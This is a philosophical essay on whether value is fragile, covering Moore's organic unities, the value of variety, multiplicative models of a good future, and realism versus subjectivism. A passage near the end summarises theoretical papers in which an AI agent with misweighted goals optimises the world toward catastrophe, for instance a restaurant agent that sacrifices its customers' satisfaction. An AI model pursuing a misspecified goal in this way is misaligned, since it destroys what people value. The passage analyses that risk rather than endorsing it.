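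MacAskill himself proposes that near-duplicates add less and less value to the world, and that the total value from any one kind of experience can't exceed a certain limit. He doesn't think copies are worthless: "Two bliss-clones is a lot better than one!" The value lost to repetition therefore depends on how many copies there are. The table uses three invented rules to compare the value of identical experiences with that of the same number of different ones. A single experience is worth about 1, and different experiences add up normally except where the first rule gives them a bonus.

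| How identical experiences count | Value lost with 10 experiences | Value lost with a million |
|---|---|---|
| Each counts fully, but variety would add a quarter to the total | 20% | 20% |
| *n* of them are worth √*n* | 68% | 99.9% |
| *n* of them are worth 1,000 × (1 − e^(−*n*/1,000)), which never reaches 1,000 | Less than 1% | 99.9% |

On all three rules, variety is better than uniformity, as Brentano held. The first never produces collapse, however long the future is. On the third, which resembles MacAskill's proposal, variety hardly matters over an evening but is essential over a sufficiently long future. A holist about variety therefore need only accept that a repetitive world is worse than a varied one. To agree with Yudkowsky, they must also believe that the value of repetition levels off, or at least grows much more slowly than the number of repetitions.

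Some intuitions support this further belief. *Population ethics and the value of variety*, a forum post, suggests that we find it hard to care much more about a hundred identical copies of our universe than about one. But people are also bad at caring about large numbers of *different* lives, so the reaction may have little to do with duplication. And if we learned that an exact copy of Earth existed in a distant galaxy, we would find it hard to believe that destroying our own planet had become a minor loss.

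Even if repetition destroys 99.9 per cent of a future's value, what remains could be very good. Under the second rule, a million repetitions of a superb experience are worth only a thousandth as much as a million different ones, but that is still as much as a thousand different superb experiences. The repeated future would be nearly worthless in absolute terms only if the repetitions added almost nothing after the first few, or if the later ones defeated the value of the earlier ones.

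MacAskill also goes further than Yudkowsky. He concludes that if there are very many possible kinds of good experience, a joyful and diverse future might still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value, because all its lives were descended from human ones and none was truly alien. On this view, adding ordinary human novelty would not be enough to bring that future close to the best. It would be odd to say that it had lost an essential ingredient, since nothing has been removed from it.

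### Good in itself, or a condition of other goods?

MacAskill considers two ways to explain our preference for variety without supposing that it is good in itself. Variety may help people learn and explore, or we may prefer it because we don't know which lives are best and want to hedge. He thinks the preference remains once we account for both. He also appeals to things that seem to matter more the first time, such as Michelangelo's *David* or the first expedition to the South Pole. These examples are better evidence about art and achievement than about happiness. Reaching the Pole is less of an achievement for the thousandth person than for the first, but a child's happiness is not worth less because other children have been happy in the same way.

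The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and benefits nobody. MacAskill accepts this, but replies that requiring every improvement to benefit individuals would also rule out any value in art, knowledge or nature apart from what they do for people. That is a fair reply to someone who already believes in such values, but it gives a committed hedonist no reason to accept them.

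Another worry is that variety doesn't seem valuable everywhere. If different joys are better than equally intense identical ones, we might expect different tortures to be worse than identical ones. MacAskill says he feels this only weakly, and he allows for a version of his view on which variety affects good experiences but not bad ones. Brentano's principle also concerns only combinations of good things. *The Reified Referent*, a response from the standpoint of someone who cares more about reducing suffering than increasing happiness, warns that a search for variety could take us away from stability and tranquillity.

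Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* offers the most direct alternative. It argues that MacAskill has the relationship between variety and value backwards, and that variety matters because value cannot arise without it. The essay draws on Wilhelm von Humboldt's idea that people need a variety of situations to develop their powers, and on John Stuart Mill's "experiments in living", through which a society discovers which ways of life are worthwhile. Nobody can work out the best life in advance and copy it, because much of the relevant knowledge comes only from living in different ways.

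This explains why trying to create a uniform world would be foolish, but the implications for a uniform world that already contains an excellent life are less clear. Moore's distinction between parts and means helps here. If variety helps people discover good lives, it is a means, like the bus ride to dinner, and a world that reached the same lives by luck could be just as good without it. But if some goods cannot exist without variety, it is part of those goods, and a uniform world would lack them.

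Relationships may be an example of the second kind. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter argues that if everyone were an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety, the friends and partners that person remembers would not exist, so all the copies would be living in something like an experience machine. Friendship may also require some difference between friends. If so, uniformity could remove a great deal of value even if variety had no value of its own. But a person can contemplate a beautiful landscape alone, so repeating her experience would not remove that good.

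A reader of MacAskill's reply proposed a way to separate the two explanations. The reader imagined copies of an improved Earth, with all its different people, friendships and discoveries, rather than copies of one happy person. Each planet has all the variety that its inhabitants' relationships and projects require. Someone who values variety only as a condition of other goods should therefore find nothing missing, while someone who values it for itself may still wish the planets were different. The reader did not find the copied Earths obviously worse than a more varied universe. Anyone who does would still have to explain why the people on the second planet add almost no value when they have everything that makes life on the first worthwhile.

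## How much value is lost when one ingredient is removed

Variety had some value under each of the three rules for counting copies, but the amount of value lost without it differed widely from rule to rule. Moore's principle allows the same variation for every ingredient of every whole. This is easy to check with his formula, *a* + *b* + *c*, because removing the second part always leaves *a* and so loses *b* + *c*.

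| First part (*a*) | Second part (*b*) | Value as a whole (*c*) | Total | Total without the second part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99 | 100 | 1 |
| 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 | 60 |
| 60 | 30 | −40 | 50 | 60 |

In the first row, a feeling worth 1 is combined with something that has no value of its own, and together they are worth 100. In the second, a conversation and some music are worth slightly more together than apart. In the third, two good things spoil each other, such as a moving funeral speech and a comic song. Leaving out the song removes something good but raises the value of the occasion from 50 to 60.

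All three are organic unities, since *c* is never zero, so we can't tell from the principle alone whether removing a part reduces the value. Knowing *c* isn't enough either, because losing an extra 99 removes 99 per cent of the total if the remaining feeling is worth 1, but only about 1 per cent if it is worth 9,900. Whether the value collapses depends on how *a* compares with the total. If we count a loss of at least 95 per cent as collapse, *a* can be at most a twentieth of what the whole was worth.

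The loss can also be greater than the value of the whole. Suppose years of gruelling training are worth −20, winning the race is worth 10, and the combination adds another 60, for a total of 50. A runner who trains just as hard but doesn't win has only the −20, so the loss is 70, or 140 per cent of the total.

### Three ingredients

The ingredients in Moore's example of the woman enjoying a landscape are emotion, cognition and true belief. The following numbers fit his ranking of their combinations. Emotion and cognition are worth 1 each, and true belief is worth nothing by itself. Combining emotion and cognition adds 40, and combining all three adds another 58, for a total of 100. Removing the true belief leaves 42, while removing either the emotion or the cognition leaves only 1.

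Replacing an ingredient with its opposite can lose more value than removing it. Moore thought the woman's state is worse if she has a false belief about whether the landscape exists than if she has no belief about it. If the false belief lowers the value of her state from 42 to 30, the loss grows from 58 to 70 per cent.

The losses from removing each ingredient are 99, 99 and 58. They add up to 256, although the whole is worth only 100, because the three removals destroy some of the same value. The final 58 disappears whichever ingredient we remove, and the 40 disappears if we remove either emotion or cognition. We therefore can't treat the loss from removing an ingredient as its share of the total.

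Moore's ranking would fit other numbers too. Suppose emotion and cognition together add 4 instead of 40, and all three add 94 instead of 58. The order stays the same, but removing true belief now leaves 6, so true belief becomes almost as important as the other two. The ranking gives us no reason to prefer the original numbers, but two of Moore's other claims support them. He called the state without true belief a great good, and he thought an imaginary object could make up for its unreality by being far more beautiful.

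Three ingredients can form four combinations of two or more, each of which could have its own value. Ten ingredients can form 1,013. Nobody has intuitions about that many combinations, so saying anything general about rich and complicated wholes requires a simpler rule.

### Goods that can make up for each other

Economists call two goods substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, as tea can for coffee. Goods are complements if each is more useful with the other, like a left shoe and a right shoe. A standard formula covers the whole range from one to the other:

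*V* = (*w*₁*x*₁^*r* + *w*₂*x*₂^*r* + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ^*r*)^(1/*r*)

Each *x* is the level of one good, and each *w* is its weight. The weights add up to 1. The exponent *r* controls how easily the goods make up for each other. When *r* is 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum. As *r* approaches 0, it becomes a weighted product, in which we raise each level to the power of its weight and multiply the results. As *r* falls further and further below zero, only the good with the lowest level counts. (Economists measure ease of substitution by 1/(1 − *r*), which they call the elasticity of substitution. It stays constant whatever the levels of the goods, so this is the constant-elasticity formula.)

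The table shows how much value remains when one of ten equally weighted goods disappears or becomes scarce. Each good starts at level 1, so the whole is initially worth 1.

| How the goods combine | One good deleted | One good cut to 1% | One good halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (*r* = 1) | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| *r* = 1/2 | 81% | 83% | 94% |
| Weighted product (*r* approaching 0) | 0% | 63% | 93% |
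| *r* = −1 | 0% | 9% | 91% |
| Only the lowest counts | 0% | 1% | 50% |

The losses in the first column range from modest to total, but those in the last column hardly change until the bottom row. Under the weighted product, removing all of a good destroys all the value, but removing half of it reduces the value only slightly. Even a millionth of the usual amount would preserve a quarter of the value.

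Fragility is sensitivity to some kind of change, so we have to say which kind we mean. A light bulb, for example, can survive great heat but not a short fall. Someone who accepts the weighted product should agree with Yudkowsky that omitting boredom or consciousness altogether would be disastrous, but could still doubt his broader claim about small errors.

The exponent also determines whether other goods can compensate for a lost one. If one good disappears, the remaining nine can restore the original value if each grows by 11 per cent on the weighted sum, or by 23 per cent when *r* is 1/2. When *r* is zero or negative, no increase in the others is enough.

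Moore's three ingredients can't all have the same exponent, because a more beautiful object can compensate for missing truth, but nothing can compensate for missing emotion. We could combine emotion and cognition with an exponent of zero or less, then combine the result with truth using an exponent above zero. This would still be only roughly right, since Moore allowed that emotion alone might have a little value.

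### A future with one flaw

Moorhouse and MacAskill use multiplication to explain how a single flaw could ruin an otherwise excellent future. They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go for humanity. A future is "mostly great" if it has at least half of that value, and a "eutopia" if it has at least 90 per cent. They ask how common mostly great futures would be if humanity survived but made no serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcome.

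Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live at any one time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They can choose among many cultures, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. People with what the pair call an "easygoing liberalism" would say this future is at least mostly great.

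In its summary of the essay, Forethought, which published it, offers a choice between this future for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of a truly best-case future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction within a few hundred years. The authors have strong intuitions in favour of the certain utopia but conclude that these intuitions are mistaken. Many readers will find this conclusion hard to accept, so the arguments for it need to be strong.

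Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most people since the invention of agriculture have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or savage punishments, and that often even the victims didn't see that these things were wrong. They think the present is a moral catastrophe too. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, which may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. People with quite different outlooks also see catastrophe in the spread of atheism, the number of abortions or the destruction of ecosystems.

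This is good evidence that a society can have a terrible flaw without noticing. It is weaker evidence that one flaw can destroy nearly all value, and the authors claim only that on each of these views the modern world has lost a significant fraction of its potential. The outlooks also contradict one another. If the spread of atheism isn't bad, the fact that some religious people consider it a catastrophe doesn't make the world less valuable.

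Future societies could have stranger flaws. If there are conscious digital beings, people might treat them as property and leave them much worse off than they could have been. But if they have full voting rights and multiply quickly, they could soon outvote humans, which might be disastrous if human values have some special importance. People might let whoever arrives first claim distant galaxies, or preserve those galaxies as wilderness when they could have supported flourishing lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill say there is often no safe option that would be great on every reasonable moral view.

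In one example about wellbeing, a civilisation fills the universe with "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no real autonomy or growth. If knowledge, friendship and achievement are good in themselves, this future could lack almost everything of value. But if only pleasant experience matters, a future of people leading rich and varied lives wastes resources that could have supported far more bliss.

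Only the first half of this example involves removing an ingredient. The bliss of the happiness machines might be nearly worthless because something else is missing from their lives. According to the hedonist, the people with rich lives aren't missing any ingredient of value, and their lives may be extremely good, but they produce less pleasure than the same resources could have produced. The essay counts both cases as ways to lose most achievable value, but only the first could be a collapse in value.

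### Multiplying instead of adding

Moorhouse and MacAskill use six scores to show that a high average doesn't guarantee a high product: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The scores average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021. In their toy model, a future's value is the product of several independent factors, each with a random score between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile, which they use here as the best feasible future, is worth 0.48.

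These figures depend heavily on using a plain product rather than the weighted product from the formula above. The weighted product of the six scores is about 0.53, so the future with one terrible score would still achieve more than half of the maximum. The next table applies three rules to the model with five random factors.

| How the five factors combine | Futures worth at least half as much as the best feasible one |
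|---|---|
| Average | About 69% |
| Weighted product | About 41% |
| Plain product | About 1.5% |

The two products rank all possible futures in the same order, because one is the fifth root of the other. They differ only in how much better one future is than another, but this difference is substantive because gambles define amounts of value. Suppose four factors are perfect and we halve the fifth. The result is as good as a 50 per cent chance of perfection on the plain product and an 87 per cent chance on the weighted product, with extinction as the alternative in both gambles. If the fifth factor is diversity, the plain product seems far too severe, because few people would accept a 50 per cent chance of extinction to make an otherwise perfect world fully diverse.

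The model also assumes the factors are independent, but a society wise enough to treat animals well may be more likely to treat digital beings well. In the extreme case where all five factors always have the same score, the average future is worth 1/6 instead of 1/32, even though the average score on each factor is unchanged.

Moorhouse and MacAskill give several reasons for modelling value as a product of its ingredients. A world of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal, and so could a world of very diverse, happy drones engineered for their work. They also draw an analogy with individual wealth, which seems to follow roughly the distribution we would expect if many factors multiplied together. Their second analogy is with wellbeing. Someone whose life is going well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression may have wellbeing closer to that of an ordinary life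 than to that of the best lives.

The analogy with wealth isn't much help, because it concerns the causes of something useful for getting other things. Wellbeing is a better comparison, but depression also damages a person's friendships and work, so some of the loss comes from its effects on the other factors. An ordinary life is also far from worthless. The wellbeing example shows that one problem can do great damage, but a sum with a large negative term could also explain that.

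On a sum, a flaw always removes the same *amount* of value, whereas on a product it always removes the same *proportion*. Suppose the inhabitants of some world are all alike. This might matter a great deal if they are conscious, but hardly at all if none of them is. A product explains why sameness matters less when consciousness is already missing. But torturing a thousand animals seems equally bad in a splendid world and in a dull one, as a sum implies. On a product, the torture would remove less value from the dull world, because that world has less value to lose.

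So neither form suits every factor. A product also gives the wrong result when factors can be negative. If happiness and freedom both scored −0.5, their product would be 0.25, and a miserable tyranny would count as better than extinction. The toy model avoids this by keeping all scores above zero, but then it can't describe a future worse than extinction.

Calculating value as a product doesn't always commit us to organic unities. If a future's value is the product of its happiness and diversity, then the future is an organic unity of the most extreme kind. Each part is worth nothing without the other, so in Moore's formula *a* and *b* are zero and *c* is the entire value. But Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe total utilitarianism as multiplicative, and on that view the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. A billion people with a wellbeing of 80 each have a total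 of 80 billion, whether we multiply or add. If average wellbeing falls to zero, the total does too, even though no value belongs only to the combination.

### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill's other argument, which doesn't depend on a list of flaws, compares moral views by how common they imply mostly great futures would be. They call a view fussy if it implies that such futures would be very rare, perhaps fewer than one in a hundred, unless people tried harder than they do today to bring about the very best outcomes. The more common such futures are on a view, the more easygoing it is. They find very few easygoing views.

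On the simplest unbounded views, value has no upper limit and grows in proportion to the resources that people use well. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value, assuming that nobody else made very good use of the other galaxies. Common-sense utopia, which is much smaller, would achieve a negligible share.

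A civilisation would also have to use its resources in nearly the best way. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a few uses to produce far more value than the rest, much as a few cities are far larger than most. They cite a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. They also quote Bertrand Russell's claim that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, though they suspect he was exaggerating. This evidence is thin, because a ratio of two between someone's best experiences, though striking, is weak evidence of what minds quite unlike ours could feel. Their point that the range of possible uses is astronomically large seems more persuasive, since it would be surprising if people found nearly the best one by accident.

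These views are fussy but not fragile in the sense used here. On these views, the value of each large region is independent of what happens elsewhere, so they don't require organic unities on a cosmic scale. If every galaxy is equally good, removing one of the 20 billion reduces the total value by one 20-billionth. The best future is very hard to reach on such a view, but that future could lose a great many of its parts and still be nearly as good.

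Bounded views put an upper limit on value. If the limit applies to the whole universe, and the universe contains a vast number of alien civilisations, then humanity can make only a tiny difference to the total. Over such a small range, value rises in almost a straight line, so these views are as fussy as unbounded ones. An easygoing view has to put a fairly low limit on the value of humanity's own contribution.

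How we combine good things with bad ones also matters. Suppose we measure both in units as large as common-sense utopia, and *g* units of good are worth 1 − 2^(−*g*). One unit is worth 0.5, ten are worth 0.999, and no amount is worth more than 1. We could apply this formula to goods and bads separately and then subtract one result from the other, or subtract the bads from the goods first and apply the formula to the remainder.

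The two methods can rank the same two futures differently. One of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples compares a future with ten units of good and one of bad to a future with five units of good and none of bad. If we value the good and the bad separately, the larger future is worth 0.499 and the smaller one 0.969. If we subtract the bad from the good first, the larger future is worth 0.998, while the smaller one is still worth 0.969.

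Counting goods and bads separately makes small evils matter enormously. According to Forethought, a civilisation that has spread as far as it can would fail to be mostly great if it put even one part in 10²² of its resources, about one star system's worth, to bad use. That would reduce its total value from almost 1 to about 0.5. This loss comes from adding something bad while all the good things remain, so it doesn't show that removing a good thing would lose as much value.

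Subtracting bads from goods first gives an easygoing view, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible. On this view, a future with a million galaxies of good things and a million galaxies of equally bad ones would be no better than extinction. Adding a single common-sense utopia around one star would bring the total to 0.5 and make this future mostly great. If there is no lower limit on how bad things can get, such views may also imply that human extinction is preferable, because even a small chance of a terrible future could outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one.

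We can avoid the first problem by multiplying average wellbeing by a number that levels off as the population grows. One more happy star system would then hardly change the average of two million galaxies. But this view is easygoing only if we apply it to humanity's contribution and ignore the rest of the universe, and many people will find that restriction arbitrary.

Someone who is unsure which view is right might give each some weight. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, a person has equal confidence in one unbounded view and two bounded ones, and the best feasible future is worth 1 on all three. Common-sense utopia is then worth slightly more than half. They reject giving the best feasible future the same value on every view, because the unbounded view's influence then depends on the size of the universe. When astronomers discovered that the universe was over a billion times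 larger than they had thought, anyone using this method would have had to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its previous weight. The methods Moorhouse and MacAskill find more plausible give unbounded views more influence, and the combined judgment is then fussy too.

They conclude that mostly-great futures are a narrow target, but one humanity might still reach if people come to agree about what is best, or through trade and compromise. In *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, a reader objected that if we will probably miss the target, we should concentrate on making society steadily better. Moorhouse replied that working toward either goal would often mean doing the same things, such as preventing a few people from gaining too much power. He added that our world, even with all the harm and pain removed, might be worth only a tiny fraction of the best feasible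 future.

On an unbounded view, a future can be worth a billionth of the best one simply because the best one is much larger, even if neither lacks any ingredient. This weakens any inference from a view's fussiness to the claim that removing one ingredient destroys most of a future's value.

### Removing an ingredient from one whole or from all of them

When value adds up across many wholes, removing an essential ingredient from only one of them reduces the total very little. In a future of a million discoveries, for example, little value is lost if consciousness is missing from one. The same holds for enhancing ingredients. Suppose a thousand people enjoy a landscape, each in a state worth 100. Removing the emotion from one person's state lowers the total value by about 0.1 per cent, while removing it from everyone's lowers it by 99 per cent. For true belief, the figures are 0.058 per cent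 and 58 per cent.

Most worlds contain more than one kind of good. In a hypothetical world, the enjoyment of beauty might make up 30 per cent of the total value, friendship 50 per cent, and the simple pleasures of children and animals 20 per cent. If everyone lost the capacity to be moved by beauty, the enjoyment of beauty might lose 99 per cent of its value, friendship 10 per cent, and simple pleasures none. The world would then lose about 35 per cent of its value. When the values of different kinds of good add up, the total loss is the average of the separate losses, weighted by each kind's share of the original value.

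It is harder for an ingredient to be essential to a whole world than to some of the things in it, because if even a tenth of the world's value doesn't depend on the ingredient, at least a tenth will remain when it is removed. Only something that nearly all value depends on could therefore be essential to a whole world, and consciousness is a better candidate than novelty.

People may also replace what they have lost. A concert without music might be worth 1 instead of 100, but if music vanished from the world, few people would keep going to concerts. If they spent those evenings with friends instead, and those evenings were worth 70, the world would lose 30 per cent of the value of its concerts, not 99 per cent. Yudkowsky's mind without boredom is different because it does not want to do anything else.

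Adding up the losses in separate wholes can understate the total loss when those wholes are parts of something larger. A scientist's ten years of work might be worth 50 if they lead nowhere and 200 if they end in a discovery. Removing the afternoon on which she understood her results would then reduce the value by 150, far more than an afternoon is usually worth. If a whole world has this kind of unity, as it might if variety makes a world better as a whole, removing an ingredient from a few places could lose more value than the sum of the losses in those places.

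An ingredient rarely vanishes everywhere by accident, but an agent that pursues the wrong goal could remove it deliberately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) models human value as made up of several attributes, and gives conditions under which pursuing any goal that omits one attribute ends in catastrophe. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, by Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), shows that things can go badly even if the agent cares about every attribute that people do but weighs them differently. It assumes that the possible levels of the attributes are bounded, and that more of any attribute is always better for both the people and the agent. The lowest human value that such a goal can produce is then the lowest on the frontier, where one attribute can increase only if another decreases. A restaurant run by such an agent might serve as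 many meals as possible and sacrifice its customers' satisfaction completely. In another of the paper's models, the world varies continuously and the agent's values may differ appreciably from ours only in a small proportion of states. However small that proportion, some permitted goal leads to the worst possible state, because the agent can overvalue that state and its closest neighbours. These theorems concern what happens as the agent's power to optimise grows without limit, and they prove that disastrous goals exist, not that training is likely to produce them. They also don't require organic unities, since value can be lost in this way even when it is a simple sum. If people value 2*x* + *y*, the agent values *x* + 2*y*, and *x* and *y* can total at most 100, the agent will choose 100 units of *y* and none of *x*, which gives people 100 instead of a possible 200.

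## Whether the loss depends on value being subjective

In the example above, people valued 2*x* + *y*, and an agent with different weights produced only half the value it could have. If 2*x* + *y* instead measured how good an outcome is, whatever anyone thinks of it, the agent would still have produced only half the possible value. This suggests that the size of a loss doesn't depend on whether value is objective.

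### One set of amounts, two readings

We can call this the neutrality argument. A theory of how parts and wholes have value assigns an amount of value to each possible state, and these amounts determine which ingredients are essential. Realists and subjectivists disagree about what makes the amounts correct. A realist thinks they describe how good each state is, while a subjectivist thinks they describe how strongly some person or group favours it, perhaps after careful thought. But if the two accept the same amounts, they must also accept the same losses, so whether value is subjective makes no difference to whether it can collapse.

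Suppose two collectors each own a complete set of twelve stamps. Anna likes every stamp for its own sake, so if she lost one, she would lose about a twelfth of what she cares about. Ben cares only about having the full set, and eleven stamps are worth almost nothing to him. If value depends on attitudes, only Ben's collection is fragile. Realists also disagree about whether value is fragile. If value is the total of everyone's pleasure, a future could lose truth, novelty and friendship without becoming worse, as long as people enjoyed themselves just as much. Moore, who was also a realist, thought that some of the best things become nearly worthless without the right emotion.

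Moore also wrote in *The Ideal* that "these complex wholes themselves", and not any constituent of them, are the rational end of action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he assumed in *Principia Ethica* that judgments about value can be objectively true. In his later book *Ethics*, he argued against the view that calling something good merely reports one's own approval. On that view, if Anna says that eleven stamps are worth having and Ben says that they aren't, both could be correctly reporting their own feelings, and they wouldn't be contradicting each other. Moore thought that people who make opposing moral judgments really do disagree.

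Late in life, Moore conceded that C. L. Stevenson's theory had as good a claim to be true as his own. Stevenson held that moral judgments express feelings instead of reporting them, so they can conflict without being true or false. Soon afterwards Moore went back to realism, and said he couldn't imagine what had induced him to consider abandoning it. If he had accepted Stevenson's theory, he could have gone on ranking the combinations of emotion, cognition and true belief exactly as before, and would have had to give up only the claim that his ranking was objectively true.

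We defined amounts of value by asking which of two gambles is better, and subjectivists and realists interpret "better" differently. For a subjectivist, the better gamble is the one that some person would prefer. A realist who calls value fragile has to believe that one gamble can be better than another whatever anyone prefers, which is a slightly stronger claim than that some states are objectively better than others. Someone who accepts only an objective ranking of states can agree that a varied future is better than a repetitive one, but not that repetition destroys 99 per cent of the value, because a ranking doesn't show how much better one state is than another.

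The neutrality argument also has a limit, since some accounts of the nature of goodness also determine which things are good. If goodness were the same property as pleasantness, for example, variety could be essential only by affecting how much pleasure there is. Moore rejected every account of this kind. In the fourth chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he compared goodness to the number two, which doesn't exist in the way a table does, although we know truths about it. He argued that we couldn't learn what is good in itself from any discovery about what is real. Even if that argument fails, realism and subjectivism, stated generally, both leave open whether value is fragile.

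### What changes if value is subjective

Moore held that if a kind of thing is good in itself, it is good in itself in all cases, so the same whole has the same value everywhere. If a future that repeats one superb experience is nearly worthless, it is nearly worthless wherever it occurs, however much its inhabitants like it. For a subjectivist, the loss is relative to someone's standards, so the future may have lost almost everything by Yudkowsky's standards and nothing by those of the mind that made it.

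A subjectivist, who thinks value depends on attitudes, can still hold that people make mistakes about it, as Sharon Street (2006) points out in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. For instance, what is good for a person may depend on the judgments she would make after bringing all her views into balance. A woman who says she would happily relive her wedding day forever could be wrong by her own standards if she hasn't noticed that she would never see her daughter grow up.

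Subjectivism can also provide a way to recover lost value. Suppose that over several centuries people come to like endless repetition as much as novelty. If the value of their world depends on their own attitudes, its lack of variety no longer makes it worse. But value can also disappear without the loss of any ingredient. If everyone came to regard friendship as worthless, a dinner that two friends enjoyed years ago would lose its value, although nothing about that evening had changed. Moore's conception of intrinsic value rules out both possibilities, since anything exactly like the original evening must be exactly as good.

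A subjectivist can also deny that a change in attitudes would restore lost value, by tying value to the attitudes people have now. A future whose inhabitants have learned to love repetition is then still poor by our standards, and no change in their attitudes can improve it. So some versions of subjectivism make value easier to restore than it is on Moore's view, while others make it just as hard.

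### Does a long list of values look human?

A better argument for connecting fragility with subjectivism concerns where all the ingredients come from. Wei Dai's post on the forum LessWrong, *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, describes complexity of value as the thesis that the things we care about don't compress into one or a few simple rules. The entry *Complexity of value* on Arbital, a website about AI alignment and related subjects, illustrates the thesis with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that are valuable in themselves, many of which seem hard to define simply. The entry contrasts value with factual reasoning, which ideally comes down to a few principles, such as preferring simple explanations and updating beliefs on evidence.

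Commenting on Wei Dai's post, the philosopher Toby Ord observed that anti-realism fits well with complex value, and realism with simple value. If value depends on what humans are like, its complexity can come from us, and Occam's razor is no objection. Natural selection gave our ancestors hunger, curiosity, sympathy and pride for many different reasons, so it isn't surprising that they wanted many things that interlock in untidy ways. A realist who thinks goodness is a basic feature of the universe might expect it to follow simpler laws. It would be a strange coincidence if the things that were good under those laws were exactly the things that one species happens to like.

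Ord thought that the forum's readers, who often seemed about 98 per cent sure that moral realism was false, were far too confident. He cited a survey in which 56 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards realism and 28 per cent towards anti-realism. Another commenter replied that the specialists were more evenly divided, with 42.5 per cent for realism and 38.2 per cent against.

Suppose we start out equally confident in realism and subjectivism, and think that a long, interlocking list of values is four times as likely if subjectivism is true. According to the argument from complexity, learning that value has this form should then lower our confidence in realism from 50 to 20 per cent. But we have learned only that people *judge* value to have this form. A realist who believes value is simple can accept the evolutionary explanation of these judgments and add that many of them are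 mistaken. The argument therefore counts against combining realism with trust in our judgments, not against realism alone.

The argument also doesn't show that a simple objective value would be robust. "Multiply happiness by truth" is as short a rule as "add happiness to truth", but it makes both ingredients essential. Kant's view that nothing is good without a good will is also short, and it makes a good will essential to the value of everything else. At most, the argument suggests that an objective law of value would have few ingredients.

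Conversely, complex values need not be fragile, as Wei Dai's own example illustrates. He imagines an alien with every human value plus a desire to fill the universe with "orgasmium" (matter that does nothing but feel pleasure), which matters far more to him than all the rest. His values are as complex as ours, but his ideal future is simple. Wei Dai suspects that humans may resemble the alien, because most of our desires are easy to satisfy with the resources of a galaxy and only a few would keep growing. Suppose nine of someone's values can contribute at most 10 units each, while a tenth can contribute 10,000. If the total is the sum of these contributions, a future without the first nine loses less than 1 per cent of it. Wei Dai adds that the argument works only if values are added together. If one of the small values multiplied the large one, leaving it out could be disastrous.

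### Moore's defence of an untidy list

Sidgwick argued for hedonism partly by claiming that a theory with several ultimate goods can't justify any definite way of weighing them against one another. Moore replied that it isn't the business of philosophy "to search for 'unity' and 'system,' at the expense of truth" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). For example, he thought that intense pain by itself is a great evil, whereas intense pleasure by itself is at most a slight good. Ethics would be simpler if pain were exactly as bad as pleasure is good, but he saw no reason to assume this.

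This seems a good reply to Sidgwick. A theory that tells us how to weigh every good is convenient, but its convenience isn't evidence that it is true. The reply is weaker against Ord's point, because people who rely on Occam's razor think that simpler theories are more likely to be true, other things being equal, so they are not sacrificing truth for simplicity.

Other things are often unequal. Chemists now recognise more than a hundred elements where some ancient philosophers recognised four, because the evidence supports the longer list. Moore thought that careful reflection on cases gives us similar evidence about what is good. But chemists eventually found a simple explanation for their list, the number of protons in each atom, and Moore offered no such explanation for his. Arithmetic may be a better comparison for him, since the pattern of the prime numbers is very complicated and nobody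 takes that as a sign that it depends on human beings. Even so, the pattern follows from a few simple axioms, whereas Moore reached each item on his list by a separate judgment. His defence therefore depends on how reliable those judgments are, and a subjectivist can explain why we would make them whether or not they were true.

### Evolution and the horror of repetition

Street develops that explanation into a dilemma for realists. She argues that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. A creature that saw danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would have left few descendants. People across many cultures believe that they have reason to do what helps them survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Hardly anyone believes the opposite, though people could have. Chimpanzees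 also seem to feel that help from another chimpanzee calls for help in return.

A realist has to explain how natural selection's influence on our judgments about value relates to truths about value that are independent of our attitudes. If there is no relation, our judgments would be close to the truth only by luck, as if we had set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer the boat. The realist could instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive the truth about value. Street thinks this is bad science, because we can explain why parents who cared for their children had more descendants without supposing that they perceived any such truth. She concludes that we should give up realism, though she says that her evolutionary claims are speculative and that her argument depends on their being roughly right.

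None of Street's examples concerns the value of wholes, so the judgment about endless repetition needs a separate explanation. *Value is Fragile* provides most of one, since Yudkowsky describes human boredom as "a particular algorithm that evolution coughed out". An animal that always returns to the best berries it has found will never find better ones, and it will go hungry when those run out. An aversion to repetition helps prevent this. The aversion probably persists when we imagine a case where there is nothing better to find and the supply never runs out. We might therefore recoil from a future that replays one superb experience even if variety has no objective value.

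This explains our dislike of such a future better than it explains the judgment that the future is almost worthless. Street distinguishes basic tendencies, which our ancestors could inherit, from full judgments, which also require language and reflection. Boredom is a basic tendency, and it might well lead us to think repetition worse than variety, but it gives us no reason to think repetition 99 per cent worse rather than 20 per cent worse.

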